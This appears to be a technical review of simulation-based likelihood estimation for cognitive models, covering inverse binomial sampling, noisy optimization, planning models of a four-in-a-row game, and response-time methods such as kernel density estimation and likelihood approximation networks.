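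One remedy is to build a small lapse rate into the model. In a two-choice task, a lapse rate of at least 1 percent keeps the expected number of draws per trial to 200 or fewer. Van Opheusden and colleagues recommend fixing the lapse rate at a small value or fitting it with a lower limit above zero. Adding a lapse rate changes the model, however, and if it is there only for convenience, researchers should give rival models the same minimum lapse rate.

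The other remedy is to stop early when the total will clearly be poor. The researcher makes one draw for every trial, then a second draw for every trial that missed, and so on, rather than finishing one trial before starting the next. After each round, the estimate for an unfinished trial is what IBS would return if the next draw were a hit, and further misses can only lower it. Once the running total falls below a chosen threshold, the final estimate must also be below it, so the researcher can stop and use the threshold instead. Drawing in rounds also lets a computer simulate many trials in parallel.

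Van Opheusden and colleagues set the threshold at the log-likelihood of a model that chooses at random. For the 600 trials of the orientation task this is −600 log 2, or −416 nats. Their searches reached it in only 2 percent of evaluations.

Early stopping brings back some bias, always upward, because it replaces the lowest estimates with a higher number. The size of the bias depends on how far the true log-likelihood is from the threshold. Suppose one repeat has a standard deviation of 25 nats. If the true value is at the threshold, half of the runs stop early and the average estimate is about 10 nats too high. If it is three standard deviations above, the bias is only about 0.01 nats. Early stopping therefore has little effect on the estimate for a model that predicts people much better than chance, but it can overestimate the log-likelihood of a model that barely beats chance.

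### How well it fits the two perception tasks

In the orientation task, IBS estimated both the sensory noise and the lapse rate with smaller error than fixed sampling at every number of draws that van Opheusden and colleagues tried. With two or three repeats, or roughly five to seven draws per trial, its errors were close to those of the exact formula. It tended to underestimate the lapse rate slightly, which they attribute to how the search algorithm handled noise and to the limits they set on the parameters.

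Their second experiment has more response options. A participant briefly sees six tilted patches, which disappear and then return with one rotated. The participant clicks on the patch that seems to have changed. Each simulated data set has 400 trials. The size of the rotation varies, so some changes are easy to notice and others are almost invisible.

The simulated participant perceives every patch in both displays with random error and chooses the patch whose perceived tilt changed most. When it lapses, it picks one of the six patches at random. The probability of a correct answer is an integral with no known formula, but a computer can evaluate it numerically for a whole data set in a few seconds. This gave van Opheusden and colleagues a nearly exact benchmark.

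More options make individual responses less probable. With a lapse rate of 1 percent, a click on the wrong patch after an obvious change has a probability of 1 in 600. At one representative setting, with sensory noise of 17.2° and a lapse rate of 10 percent, fixed sampling substantially underestimated the noise with fewer than 50 draws per trial, and underestimated the lapse rate even with 100. IBS estimated the noise more accurately with one repeat than fixed sampling did with 20 draws, and the lapse rate more accurately with two repeats than fixed sampling did with 50. If the model is correct, each repeat takes about six draws per trial here.

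When the sensory noise is very high, the participant's answers look much like guesses, so noise and lapses are hard to tell apart in the data. In this case, the benchmark fits, which used the nearly exact likelihood, gave biased estimates of the noise, and both sampling methods happened to do better. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute this to an interaction with the search algorithm and warn that it need not hold in general. Across the full set of simulations, IBS also showed some bias in the lapse rate, although much less than fixed sampling.

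The log-likelihood loss is the shortfall in exact log-likelihood at the fitted parameters. It followed the same pattern as in the orientation task. The loss was 1 to 2 nats for IBS after a few repeats, but well above 1 nat for fixed sampling even with many draws.

A loss of 1 to 2 nats is small next to the 5 to 10 nats that researchers regard as strong evidence, but it can still matter. AIC subtracts one nat of log-likelihood for each parameter. If the search loses 2 nats on a complicated model and none on a simple one, the comparison penalises the complicated model as if it had two extra parameters.

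### Whether bias does more harm than noise

Van Opheusden and colleagues argue that researchers should worry more about bias than about noise. They observe that bias can make a researcher confident of something false, while noise makes the researcher less confident. This is in addition to their points about averaging and parameter searches in section 1. Researchers can use the values of K to estimate how noisy an IBS estimate is, and can reduce the noise with more repeats.

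Work on other kinds of simulators supports the concern. *Derivative-Free Estimation of the Score Vector and Observed Information Matrix* (2013) discusses particle filters, which estimate the likelihood of a time series by simulating many histories of its hidden state. The likelihood estimate is unbiased, but its logarithm has a bias of order 1/M for M simulated histories, and averaging repeated log-likelihood estimates does not reduce that bias. *Scalable simulation-based inference for implicitly defined models using a metamodel* (2023) warns that the bias of simulated log-likelihoods can be large and hard to estimate.

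For the participant with 12 gross errors, fixed sampling with 50,000 runs per model nearly always favoured the wrong model. With about the same number of runs, IBS can make 17 repeats for the model with a 1 percent lapse rate and 66 for the one with 10 percent. Its estimate of the difference in log-likelihood is right on average and has a standard deviation of 1.4 nats, compared with about 2 for fixed sampling. IBS improves on both bias and noise here because it uses most of its draws on the 12 errors, where more draws are needed.

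The case for IBS is weaker when all the responses have similar probabilities and draws are plentiful. Adding a half to both counts nearly removes the bias when every trial has at least five expected hits, although van Opheusden and colleagues say that no easy technique can remove the bias from a biased estimate. In the example with p = 0.1 and 100 draws per trial, this correction leaves a total error of about 7 nats, against 8 for the average of ten IBS repeats. With 10 draws per trial, it leaves a bias of about 68 nats, while one IBS repeat has a standard deviation of 25 nats. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared total errors on the orientation task and found IBS better with as few as 10 trials and far better with 100 or more. However, they compared it with the version that adds one, so its advantage over adding a half is probably smaller.

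The claim that no search algorithm can handle bias is also too strong. Bias misleads a search only if it moves the highest point of the log-likelihood. Fixed sampling recovered the participant's preference for "left" or "right" with a single draw per trial, despite an enormous bias in the log-likelihood.

Noise can turn into bias when a search picks the highest of several noisy estimates, because the estimate it picks tends to be too high. If eight parameter settings were equally good and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 nats, the highest would be about 11 nats too high on average. For this reason, Van Opheusden and colleagues recommend estimating the log-likelihood again at the chosen setting. The new estimate has to use only fresh draws.

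An unbiased estimate can also have too much variance to be useful. In *Unbiased Monte Carlo Computation of Smooth Functions of Expectations via Taylor Expansions*, Blanchet, Chen and Glynn (2015) remove the bias from functions of a simulated average by cutting off a Taylor series at a random point. They say this typically increases the variance, which makes it mainly of theoretical interest for the basic problem. The usual version divides each term by the probability of reaching it, to compensate for runs that stopped earlier. *Bias-Free Scalable Gaussian Processes via Randomized Truncations* (2021) notes that if long runs are very rare, their terms receive very large weights and the variance can be high.

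In *Towards a Turnkey Approach to Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimation of Smooth Functions*, Chopin, Crucinio and Singh (2024) found that with earlier unbiased estimators designed for the logarithm, either the estimate or the computing time could have infinite variance. In their experience, performance also depends heavily on settings such as the point around which the series is expanded and the distribution of the stopping point. They propose ways to choose these settings automatically. They also reuse all the draws in every term, so that the variance shrinks as the average number of draws grows.

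IBS can also be seen as a randomly cut series, but it needs no such choices. The k-th term of the series for log p is −(1 − p)^k/k, and the chance that a run gets that far, with k misses in a row, is (1 − p)^k. Dividing the term by this chance leaves −1/k, which stays bounded and doesn't depend on the unknown p. This cancellation requires each draw to be either a hit or a miss. When draws give graded probabilities instead, as they do for models with accessible latent variables, the cancellation is lost and the warnings of Chopin and colleagues apply.

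## Fitting and comparing planning models of a board game

Van Opheusden and colleagues developed IBS while modeling how people play a version of four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so strong play requires looking several moves ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used the game to test whether better players plan further ahead than beginners.

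Unlike the two perception tasks, this model has no exact or nearly exact likelihood to check against, so every estimate has to come from simulated moves.

### How the model chooses a move

The model scores positions with a rule of thumb and explores the most promising ones further, a method called heuristic search. The score of a position is

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + noise.

Each f counts a feature of the board, such as three pieces in a line with the fourth square free, and each w is that feature's weight. The opponent's features count negatively. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

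To choose a move, the model goes through these steps:

1. With a small probability, the lapse rate, it plays a random legal move and skips the rest.
2. It drops each feature at each place on the board with probability δ and ignores the dropped ones throughout the search. This imitates a player who overlooks a threat.
3. It scores every legal move and prunes (discards) those that score more than a threshold ξ below the best one.
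4. It follows the best line of play found so far, scores the possible next moves, prunes again and updates the scores of the earlier moves.
5. After each round it stops with a fixed probability, and then plays the move with the highest score.

Suppose two candidate moves score 2.3 and 1.8. The model evaluates the opponent's replies to the first move and finds one that lowers that move's score to 0.3. The second move now has the higher score, so the model explores it next.

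Calculating the probability of a move would require adding up the probabilities of every search that could lead to it. The board has 45 lines of four squares, so even one feature per line gives 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, combinations of kept and dropped features. The model also adds fresh noise to every position it scores, so a search of 50 rounds with 20 legal moves each involves about 1,000 noise values. The probability is an integral over all these noise values, summed over every possible length of search.

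### Recovering known parameters

In 2020, van Opheusden and colleagues tested whether they could recover the parameters of simulated players. They fixed the feature weights, the average search length and the lapse rate, and estimated the value noise σ, the pruning threshold ξ and the drop rate δ. Each data set had one simulated move for each of 100 positions, drawn at random from 5,482 positions from games between people. They created 100 data sets at each of 120 parameter settings and fitted them using either a fixed number of draws per move, up to 100, or up to three repeats of IBS.

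Three repeats took about 80 draws per move, or about 27 per repeat. A correct model would take about 20 per repeat, which is the number of legal moves in a typical position. Settings that fit poorly take more draws.

| Parameter | Fixed sampling | IBS |
|---|---|---|
| Value noise σ | Too low even with 100 draws | Accurate with about a quarter as many draws |
| Pruning threshold ξ | Severely biased with few draws | About as accurate with one repeat as fixed sampling with 50 draws |
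| Drop rate δ | Strongly biased with up to 35 draws | Also biased, with a similar total error |

IBS did no better on the drop rate because its estimates were pulled towards 0.25, the middle of the range the researchers had given the search algorithm as plausible. They suggest that the log-likelihood changes so little with the drop rate that noise hid the differences, which left the algorithm near its starting assumptions. Fixed sampling was biased downward, which happened to reduce its variance when the true rate was low. Without an exact likelihood, it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from sampling and how much from having only 100 moves.

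### Searching for a maximum through noise

The log-likelihood is always nearly flat close to its maximum. In large samples, it falls by half a nat when a parameter moves one standard error from its best value, and by 4.5 nats when the parameter moves three. One IBS repeat over 100 moves that each have a probability of 0.05 has a standard deviation of 12 nats, so an algorithm that compared settings two at a time would mostly be responding to noise.

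The remedy is to combine estimates from many settings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar log-likelihoods. It predicts the log-likelihood at any other setting from the noisy estimates made so far, and it estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Researchers call it a surrogate because the algorithm can use its predictions instead of running the simulator.

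Bayesian Adaptive Direct Search (BADS), the algorithm used in the 2020 experiments, alternates between two stages. One stage tries points on a random mesh around the best setting so far. The other fits a Gaussian process to nearby estimates and tries a setting that is predicted to be good or for which the prediction is still uncertain. The mesh keeps the search going when the Gaussian process is misleading. Van Opheusden and colleagues say BADS works well with a few hundred to a few thousand evaluations.

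The computation the surrogate needs grows faster than the number of distinct settings, so adding IBS repeats at a setting already tried can take less computation than trying a new one. However, the version of BADS in these experiments inferred one noise level for each neighbourhood and did not use the variance that IBS supplies with each estimate.

### Luck at the maximum

The highest estimate in a search is usually high partly by luck. If 100 settings were equally good and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 12 nats, the highest would be about 30 nats too high on average, or 39 with 1,000 settings. The bias is smaller in real searches, because most settings are clearly worse than the best and a surrogate averages over neighbours, but some of it remains.

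Luck can also bias a comparison between models. If a researcher uses ten repeats per evaluation for model A and one for model B, luck in the same example adds about 10 nats to A's estimated log-likelihood and 30 to B's. This gives B a false advantage of 20 nats, even though every estimate was unbiased. A longer search for one model has a similar effect.

In the 2020 board-game experiment, the researchers ran BADS from eight starting points for each data set. They re-estimated the log-likelihood at each of the eight solutions with ten times as many repeats, and kept the solution with the highest new estimate. The extra repeats make the choice more reliable, but the highest estimate still tends to be too high, because random error helps determine which one is highest. In the example, after a search with one repeat per evaluation, the new estimates would have a standard deviation of 3.8 nats,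 and the highest of eight for equally good solutions would be about 5 nats too high on average. The estimate used in a model comparison should therefore come from fresh draws made after the choice.

That final estimate is unbiased for the chosen setting, but that setting is rarely the true maximum, so the estimate slightly understates the maximum log-likelihood. The shortfall was 1 to 2 nats in the perception tasks, but nobody can measure it directly for the board game.

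### Averaging over the parameters

A researcher who compares marginal likelihoods does not need a single best setting, but does need to integrate over all the plausible ones. Acerbi (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Monte Carlo with Noisy Likelihoods*, extended a method for doing this to log-likelihoods that contain noise. Variational Bayesian Monte Carlo (VBMC) looks for a distribution q, a mixture of bell curves, that is as close as possible to the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data. It does so by maximising the evidence lower bound:

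ELBO = average of (log-likelihood + log prior) over q + entropy of q.

The entropy measures how spread out q is. The ELBO is never greater than the log marginal likelihood, and equals it when q equals the posterior. Because the log-likelihood enters the ELBO as an average, unbiased noise in its estimates tends to cancel, but bias in them also biases the ELBO.

VBMC also uses a Gaussian process as a surrogate. In each round it evaluates five new settings, refits the surrogate and adjusts q. The original version chose settings where the surrogate was uncertain and the posterior seemed high, which fails with noisy estimates. Acerbi prefers a rule that predicts how much a new evaluation would reduce the uncertainty across all of q, taking the noise into account.

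Acerbi tested the method on nine problems with three to nine parameters, most of them using real data from people, rats or neurons. All had likelihoods that could be computed, so the correct answers were known. The budget was 50 × (D + 2) evaluations for D parameters, and the target was an error below 1 nat in the log marginal likelihood. The new rule gave good approximations within this budget, while several other methods failed on the harder problems. However, VBMC computes its ELBO from the surrogate, so the reported value can be too high as well as too low.

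Acerbi also varied the noise and found that results were acceptable with a standard deviation of up to about 7 nats per evaluation, but recommends 3 or less for hard problems. The noise estimate can be rough. When it was typically wrong by up to a factor of about two, performance fell by at most around 25 percent.

Reaching that level of noise can take a lot of simulation. For one rat's 10,000 choices between two options, 500 repeats of IBS gave a standard deviation of 3.2 nats. At about two draws per choice, one evaluation takes 10 million simulated choices, and all 550 evaluations take 5.5 billion. In the board-game example, a standard deviation of 3 nats takes 16 repeats, or 32,000 simulated moves per evaluation. A model with three parameters would need 250 evaluations, or 8 million moves.

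### Confidence intervals from simulated log-likelihoods

Joonha Park's method in *Scalable simulation-based inference for implicitly defined models using a metamodel* gives confidence intervals for the fitted parameters. It estimates the log-likelihood at many parameter settings around the maximum and fits a parabola to these estimates. For one parameter θ, the parabola is a + bθ + cθ², and the estimate of θ is the location of its peak, −b/(2c).

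The peak is uncertain because the simulations are noisy and because the data are a finite sample, so another experiment would have given a different curve. Running more simulations reduces only the simulation noise.

Statisticians usually judge the second kind from the curvature: the sharper the peak, the smaller the error. With n observations, let nK₂ be the curvature and nK₁ the variance of the curve's slope from one data set to another. The variance of the peak due to the data is then

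K₁/(nK₂²).

For the exact log-likelihood of a correct model, K₁ and K₂ are equal, so the curvature alone is enough. They generally differ when the curve comes from the logarithm of an unbiased likelihood estimate, because taking the logarithm introduces a bias that can change with θ. Park points out that an earlier method by Ionides and colleagues did not account for this. The new method estimates K₁ separately by dividing the data into nearly independent blocks. IBS avoids the problem because its estimates of the log-likelihood are unbiased.

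If the bias changes with θ, it can move the peak. Park's interval is then for the shifted peak rather than the true parameter, and more simulations at the same precision do not correct this. Park accepts the risk because methods without this bias need far too many simulations for large data sets.

The number of simulated log-likelihoods should grow at least in proportion to the number of observations, or simulation noise will dominate the interval. It should grow more slowly than the square of the number of observations, because with very precise estimates the true curve's departures from a parabola start to matter. In Park's example, with a time series of 200 points, five estimates at each of 21 parameter values were enough to draw the parabola and construct 90 and 95 percent intervals. The R package *sbim*, available on R-universe, computes the intervals and suggests where to simulate next.

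Suppose one parameter of the board-game model is unknown, and a researcher runs 1,600 single IBS repeats at values spread evenly over three standard errors on either side of the log-likelihood's peak. A curve fitted to these estimates would locate the peak to within about 0.17 standard errors, even though each estimate has a noise of 12 nats and the log-likelihood falls by only 4.5 nats between the peak and either end of the range. The repeats take 3.2 million simulated moves in total.

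### Do stronger players plan further ahead?

The model in van Opheusden and colleagues' 2023 study has ten parameters: five feature weights, the pruning threshold, the stopping probability, the lapse rate, the drop rate and a factor that scales the features of the player whose turn it is. The value noise is fixed at one because doubling it would have the same effect as halving the weights and the threshold.

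They estimated log-likelihoods with IBS and maximised them with multilevel coordinate search, which also does not need gradients. Fitting one model to one participant took about an hour on 20 processor cores. They compared the model with 22 alternatives using fivefold cross-validation, fitting each model to four fifths of a participant's moves, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every move had been used for testing. A log-likelihood estimate that is too high by chance during fitting cannot raise the score on the held-out moves.

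Some alternatives lacked a component, such as pruning, while others replaced or added one. The comparison showed that a good model needs board features, a search through future moves and a way to overlook features. The researchers chose their main model as a simple representative of the models with all three. It correctly predicted 41 percent of held-out moves by 40 people who had played each other.

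A full recovery test was impractical because repeating the 2020 design, with its 12,000 data sets, would take 500 days at an hour per fit. The researchers instead checked, among other things, whether two independent fits to the same participants agreed. This can reveal noise in the fitting, but not a bias that affects both fits in the same way, like the pull towards 0.25 in the earlier experiment. A constant pull like that would make changes in the drop rate look smaller than they are, so it would not by itself create a trend.

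Planning depth is the length of the best line of play in the model's search, averaged over a fixed set of positions. Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their planning depth increased by about one move from the first session to the last, and they overlooked fewer features. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess, rose by 90 points. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention.

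In another experiment, players with 20 seconds per move planned about 0.6 moves deeper than players with 5 seconds, but did not play better. By the model's estimates, they also overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, planning again deepened with experience, and this time the feature weights improved too.

The increase in planning depth with expertise is more certain than the depth itself. The model estimates that people plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than players report or earlier studies found. One reason is that the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When the researchers added a rule that stops the search at that point, the estimated depth fell, but the effect of expertise remained. Playing strength also correlated with planning depth under every alternative model in which depth can vary.

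In *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the study, Gobet and Waters (2023) accept that players search more deeply as they improve. They place the result in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from looking ahead or from recognising patterns. In the study's memory experiment, experienced players were better than novices at reconstructing the features that the model uses, which suggests that looking ahead and recognising patterns are connected.

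Other researchers have since reused the game and the model. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) trained neural networks on a large set of games to estimate how well any model could predict people's moves. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) had patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe play on the same board. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) adapted the model to represent an expert player, setting the search to 636 rounds per move, the average estimated from the 2023 data.

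IBS has also been useful for simpler choices. In *Corrective feedback guides human perceptual decision-making by informing about the world state* (2023), Lee, Lee and colleagues asked 30 people to judge whether rings were small or large, and told them after each answer whether it was correct. In one model, this feedback is a reward that makes the same answer more attractive, while in the other it is information about which sizes are common. The second model explained the answers better, because the effect of feedback reversed when the ring's size had been obvious.

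Each participant gave 5,100 answers. With two options, one IBS repeat takes only about 10,200 draws, but the noise adds up across answers, and its standard deviation could be as high as 54 nats. In that case, averaging 100 repeats, or about a million draws, would still leave a standard deviation of 5.4 nats.

### A budget for comparing two models

Suppose two planning models both give each of 100 observed moves a probability near 0.05, the same as random play with 20 legal moves. At that probability, the IBS estimate has a variance of 1.44 per move, or 144 for the data set. The estimated difference in log-likelihood between the two models has twice that variance, 288, and averaging R repeats per model reduces it to 288/R. Each repeat takes an average of 20 × 100 = 2,000 simulated moves per model.

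| Repeats per model | Standard deviation of the difference (nats) | Chance that a true lead of 5 nats appears reversed | Simulated moves, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 38% | 4,000 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 18% | 40,000 |
| 72 | 2.0 | 0.6% | 288,000 |
| 288 | 1.0 | less than 1 in a million | 1.15 million |

A standard deviation of 1 nat therefore takes about 290 repeats per model. At 636 rounds of search per move, 1.15 million moves take over 700 million rounds. Still, the final comparison need not take more computation than the fitting, since fitting a model with 1,000 evaluations of one repeat each uses 2 million moves.

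IBS needs more simulated moves than some other methods to reach this precision. Mendo's formula, applied to runs that each continue to a chosen number of hits, needs about 190 hits per move and 760,000 simulated moves in total. A fixed 3,800 draws per move would require the same total, and with 190 expected hits its bias would be negligible. IBS repeats are more useful during the search, when a researcher can make only a few draws per setting.

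Pooling over participants reduces the number of repeats each person needs. With 40 participants and 100 moves each, seven repeats per model are enough to estimate the average difference between the models with a standard deviation of 1 nat. This still takes about 1.1 million simulated moves, but they cover 40 people instead of one.

More repeats may not be worthwhile, because participants differ in how much better one model fits them than the other. If one model's true lead in log-likelihood varies between participants with a standard deviation of 10 nats, the average over 40 people has a standard error of 1.6 nats even with exact likelihoods. Estimating the likelihoods with seven repeats raises this only to 1.9 nats, so recruiting more participants would help more than simulating more moves.

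Pooling participants does not help a researcher find which model best describes a particular person. That still takes about 290 repeats per model for a standard deviation of 1 nat. Pooling also does not remove bias. If choosing the parameters with the highest noisy estimate inflates one model's log-likelihood by 5 nats for every participant, the average difference between the models is wrong by 5 nats however many people take part.

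## Models of response times, where no draw matches exactly

Many experiments record response times as well as answers. Response times can separate explanations that choices alone cannot, such as whether a participant who makes many errors finds the patches hard to judge or answers too hastily. But because time is continuous, IBS would practically never get an exact match and so would never finish.

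### Evidence that builds up to a boundary

The most widely used model of such data is the drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision between "left" and "right" as a running total of noisy evidence that starts between two boundaries. The participant answers "right" if the total reaches the upper boundary first and "left" if it reaches the lower one. In each short time step dt, the total changes by

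v dt + noise,

where the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and variance dt. The drift rate v measures how strong the evidence is. The other parameters are the distance a of each boundary from zero, the starting point, and a non-decision time for seeing the patch and pressing the key.

With v = 1, a = 1 and a starting point of zero, the simulated participant answers "right" 88 percent of the time and takes an average of 0.76 seconds to decide. Moving the boundaries out to a = 1.5 raises these figures to 95 percent and 1.36 seconds, so the model can represent a participant who trades speed for accuracy.

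The likelihood of a response is now a density, the probability per second of giving a particular answer at a particular time. *Likelihood approximation networks (LANs) for fast inference of simulation models* (Fengler, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2021) explains that a computer can evaluate this density quickly for the basic model, although the formula is an infinite sum. If the drift rate, starting point and non-decision time also vary from trial to trial, the computer has to integrate over them, which takes 10 to 100 times as long. Other variants, such as some models in which the boundaries close in over time or the evidence makes sudden jumps, need more elaborate numerical methods or can only be simulated. Fengler and colleagues argue that researchers often choose the standard models for convenience, even when another model might be better.

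### Accepting near misses

The simplest remedy is to round response times into bins and treat each bin as a discrete response. Van Opheusden and colleagues instead recommend approximate IBS, which centres a window on each observed response. A draw counts as a hit if it gives the same answer within a tolerance ε of the observed time. The estimate of the log density is then

IBS estimate of log p − log(2ε),

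where p is the probability of a hit and 2ε is the width of the window. Subtracting log(2ε) turns a probability into a density. It has no effect on a comparison between two models that use the same window.

Suppose the density at the observed time is 1 per second. A tolerance of 5 milliseconds gives a window of 10 milliseconds, so p = 0.01 and a hit takes 100 draws on average. Halving the window doubles the number of draws, but the noise hardly changes:

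| Window | Hit probability | Expected draws | Standard deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.1 | 10 | 1.14 |
| 10 ms | 0.01 | 100 | 1.26 |
| 5 ms | 0.005 | 200 | 1.27 |
| 1 ms | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.28 |

For 500 such trials and a 10-millisecond window, one repeat takes 50,000 draws and gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 28 nats. Reducing this to 1 nat takes about 800 repeats, or 40 million draws.

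Slow responses can greatly increase the number of draws needed. In a discrete task with a correct model, the average number of draws per trial equals the number of possible responses. With response times, each window-length of time adds about one draw for each possible answer. A task with two answers, a 2-second deadline and 10-millisecond windows therefore takes about 400 draws per trial on average (2 × 200). Without a deadline, response times have no upper limit, and neither does the expected number of draws. Researchers then need early stopping or a cut-off for very slow responses.

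The window also biases the estimate, because the method estimates the average density across the window rather than the density at the observed time. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect the bias to vanish as ε shrinks, under conditions they did not work out. They suggest either accepting the approximation or extrapolating to ε = 0, and left tests of the method to later work.

### Smoothing the draws

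Approximate IBS discards a draw that misses the window by a millisecond. A kernel density estimate uses it, by replacing each simulated time with a small bump and adding up the bumps. For M simulated times x₁ to x_M, the estimated density at an observed time t is

f̂(t) = (1/M) Σ K((t − x_j)/h)/h,

where K is the shape of the bump, usually a bell curve, and the bandwidth h is its width. For two possible answers, the researcher adds up the bumps for each answer separately but still divides by the total number of draws. The area under each curve is then the estimated probability of that answer.

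Turner and Sederberg brought this method into cognitive modeling in 2014, and it became known as probability density approximation. It has a large advantage over IBS because one set of draws can serve every trial with the same stimulus. If 500 trials share a stimulus, 10,000 draws amount to 20 per trial. If every trial has a different stimulus, each needs its own set. The method also suits response times because they are single numbers. If the data were images with thousands of pixels, hardly any draw would land near a given image.

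Holmes (2014), in *A practical guide to non-parametric approximate Bayesian computation*, speeds up the calculation. Evaluating 10,000 bumps at 1,000 observed times takes 10 million steps. Holmes instead sorts the draws into a fine grid of 1,024 bins, smooths the whole grid with a fast Fourier transform, and estimates the density at each observed time by drawing straight lines between grid points. Smoother curves could give negative densities.

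The choice of bandwidth trades bias against variance. Approximately,

bias of f̂ = h² f″/2

variance of f̂ = 0.28 f/(Mh)

for a bell-shaped bump, where f is the true density and f″ its curvature. A wide bump lowers the peaks of the density and raises its tails, while a narrow one leaves few draws contributing at any point.

These two errors partly cancel over a data set, because a correct model produces observations in both the peaks and the tails. What remains always lowers the correct model's score on average. If the true response times follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, smoothing widens it to √(s² + h²), and the expected loss per trial is

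½ [log(1 + h²/s²) − h²/(s² + h²)].

For s = 200 milliseconds and 10,000 draws, the trade-off looks like this, with the noise calculated at a density of 1 per second:

| Bandwidth | Loss from smoothing over 500 trials (nats) | Noise in one trial's log density (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | less than 0.001 | 0.075 |
| 20 ms | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| 50 ms | 0.5 | 0.024 |
| 100 ms | 5.8 | 0.017 |
| 200 ms | 48 | 0.012 |

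The loss grows with about the fourth power of the bandwidth, so a moderate bandwidth does little harm, but a slightly larger one can decide the outcome of a model comparison. The same calculation applies to approximate IBS, where a 100-millisecond window smooths about as much as a bandwidth of 29 milliseconds. That loses only 0.05 nats in this example, so the 10-millisecond window would waste most of its draws. Real response-time distributions rise more steeply on the fast side than a bell curve does, so smoothing distorts them more.

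Holmes tested how this affects model comparison. One data set had 1,000 observations from a mixture of two bell curves with standard deviations of 1, centred ten units apart. A standard rule for choosing the bandwidth gave 0.67 because it uses the overall spread of the data, which the gap between the curves inflates. The average fitted parameters differed by less than 0.1 percent from those with a bandwidth of 0.2, but the log-likelihood was off by about 38 nats. The formula above predicts a loss of about 30 nats at a bandwidth of 0.67 and 0.4 nats at 0.2.

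In another test, Holmes fitted 1,000 choices and response times with the linear ballistic accumulator, a model in which evidence for each answer grows linearly until the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. The model's likelihood has an exact formula. The kernel estimates recovered nearly the same parameters, but the deviance information criterion (DIC) was off by 10 to 20 points. DIC is similar to AIC but is used for Bayesian fits, and researchers often treat a difference of 10 as strong evidence for one model over another.

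When the bandwidth stays fixed, more draws do not reduce these errors, as Holmes found. Holmes concluded that only a smaller bandwidth can reduce them, but more draws make a smaller bandwidth usable. With the best bandwidth for each number of draws, halving the error in the density takes nearly six times as many draws, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

Smoothing can bias two models' log-likelihoods by different amounts even when the bandwidth is the same, so the bias doesn't cancel when they are compared. If each model is correct, one with sharply peaked response times loses more log-likelihood than one with a broad distribution. Smoothing can even help a wrong model whose predicted times are too concentrated, because the extra width brings its predictions closer to the data.

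Rare slow responses cause a different problem, because a single one could outweigh everything else in the data. Suppose an observed time is 100 milliseconds later than the slowest of 10,000 draws, and the bandwidth is 10 milliseconds. The observation is ten bandwidths from the nearest draw, so its estimated log density is about −56 nats, when the true value might be near −8. If the model includes a 1 percent lapse rate, with lapses spread evenly over two answers and 2 seconds, the log density cannot fall below −6 nats within that range.

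Noise in the estimates also slows down Bayesian fitting. Holmes used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the posterior by proposing one parameter setting after another and accepting each with a probability that depends on its likelihood and prior. If a setting's likelihood is overestimated by chance, the method tends to accept that setting and then get stuck there. In the accumulator example, with 10,000 draws per estimate, the method accepted only about 6 percent of proposals. Re-estimating the current setting's likelihood every three steps raised this to 17 or 18 percent.

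### Response times in cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a general simulation of the mind that combines perception, memory and action. ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought – Rational) is one widely used architecture. Stocco and colleagues looked at 15 journal papers on ACT-R from the previous two years and found that none used likelihood to evaluate models. Researchers instead used correlations or squared errors to measure how closely the average predictions matched the data.

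Stocco and colleagues recommend likelihood partly because it can combine choices and response times in one score, which neither of those measures can do. They also say that likelihood does not depend on the units of measurement, but for response times this is true only of differences in log-likelihood between models.

Architectures specify how each component works, but usually not the probability of the final response. In ACT-R, a memory with activation A takes

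F e^(−A)

seconds to retrieve, where F is a constant. Activation is higher for memories used often or recently, and random noise makes it vary. Each action adds a fixed time, 50 milliseconds by default. A response may need several retrievals and actions, and the choice of each can depend on the results of the last.

Stocco and colleagues propose running the model repeatedly and estimating the distribution of its responses. They say a normal curve with the simulated mean and standard deviation is adequate in most cases, and suggest a kernel density estimate for more complicated ones.

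The normal curve is a risky choice for retrieval times. If the noise in A is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single retrieval time has a skewed, log-normal distribution. A normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation lowers the log-likelihood by 0.19 nats per response on average, or 19 nats over 100 responses. More runs would not reduce this loss, because the curve has the wrong shape. Fitting the normal curve to the logarithm of the retrieval time and converting the density back to seconds would remove the loss in this example.

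### Training a network to replace the simulations

Kernel estimates require new simulations at every parameter setting. Fengler and colleagues estimate that one Bayesian fit needs about 200,000 likelihood evaluations with 100,000 draws each, or 20 billion simulated responses. Even at half a second per evaluation, the fit takes 28 hours. The researcher then discards the simulations and starts again for the next participant.

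Their alternative is a likelihood approximation network (LAN), a neural network that takes the parameters, the answer and the response time as inputs and returns a log density. They train it in three steps:

1. They choose 1.5 million parameter settings and simulate 100,000 responses at each, for a total of 150 billion.
2. They make a kernel density estimate for each setting.
3. They pick 1,000 response times per setting, including some very improbable ones, and train the network to reproduce the logarithm of the kernel estimate at those times.

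The training simulations took as much computation as seven or eight conventional fits, but the network can be reused for any number of participants. With it, fits took minutes instead of a day. Rough experiments suggested that a tenth of the training data would have worked almost as well. Fengler and colleagues also used 300 billion simulated responses to train a second type of network, which predicts a whole histogram of response times at once.

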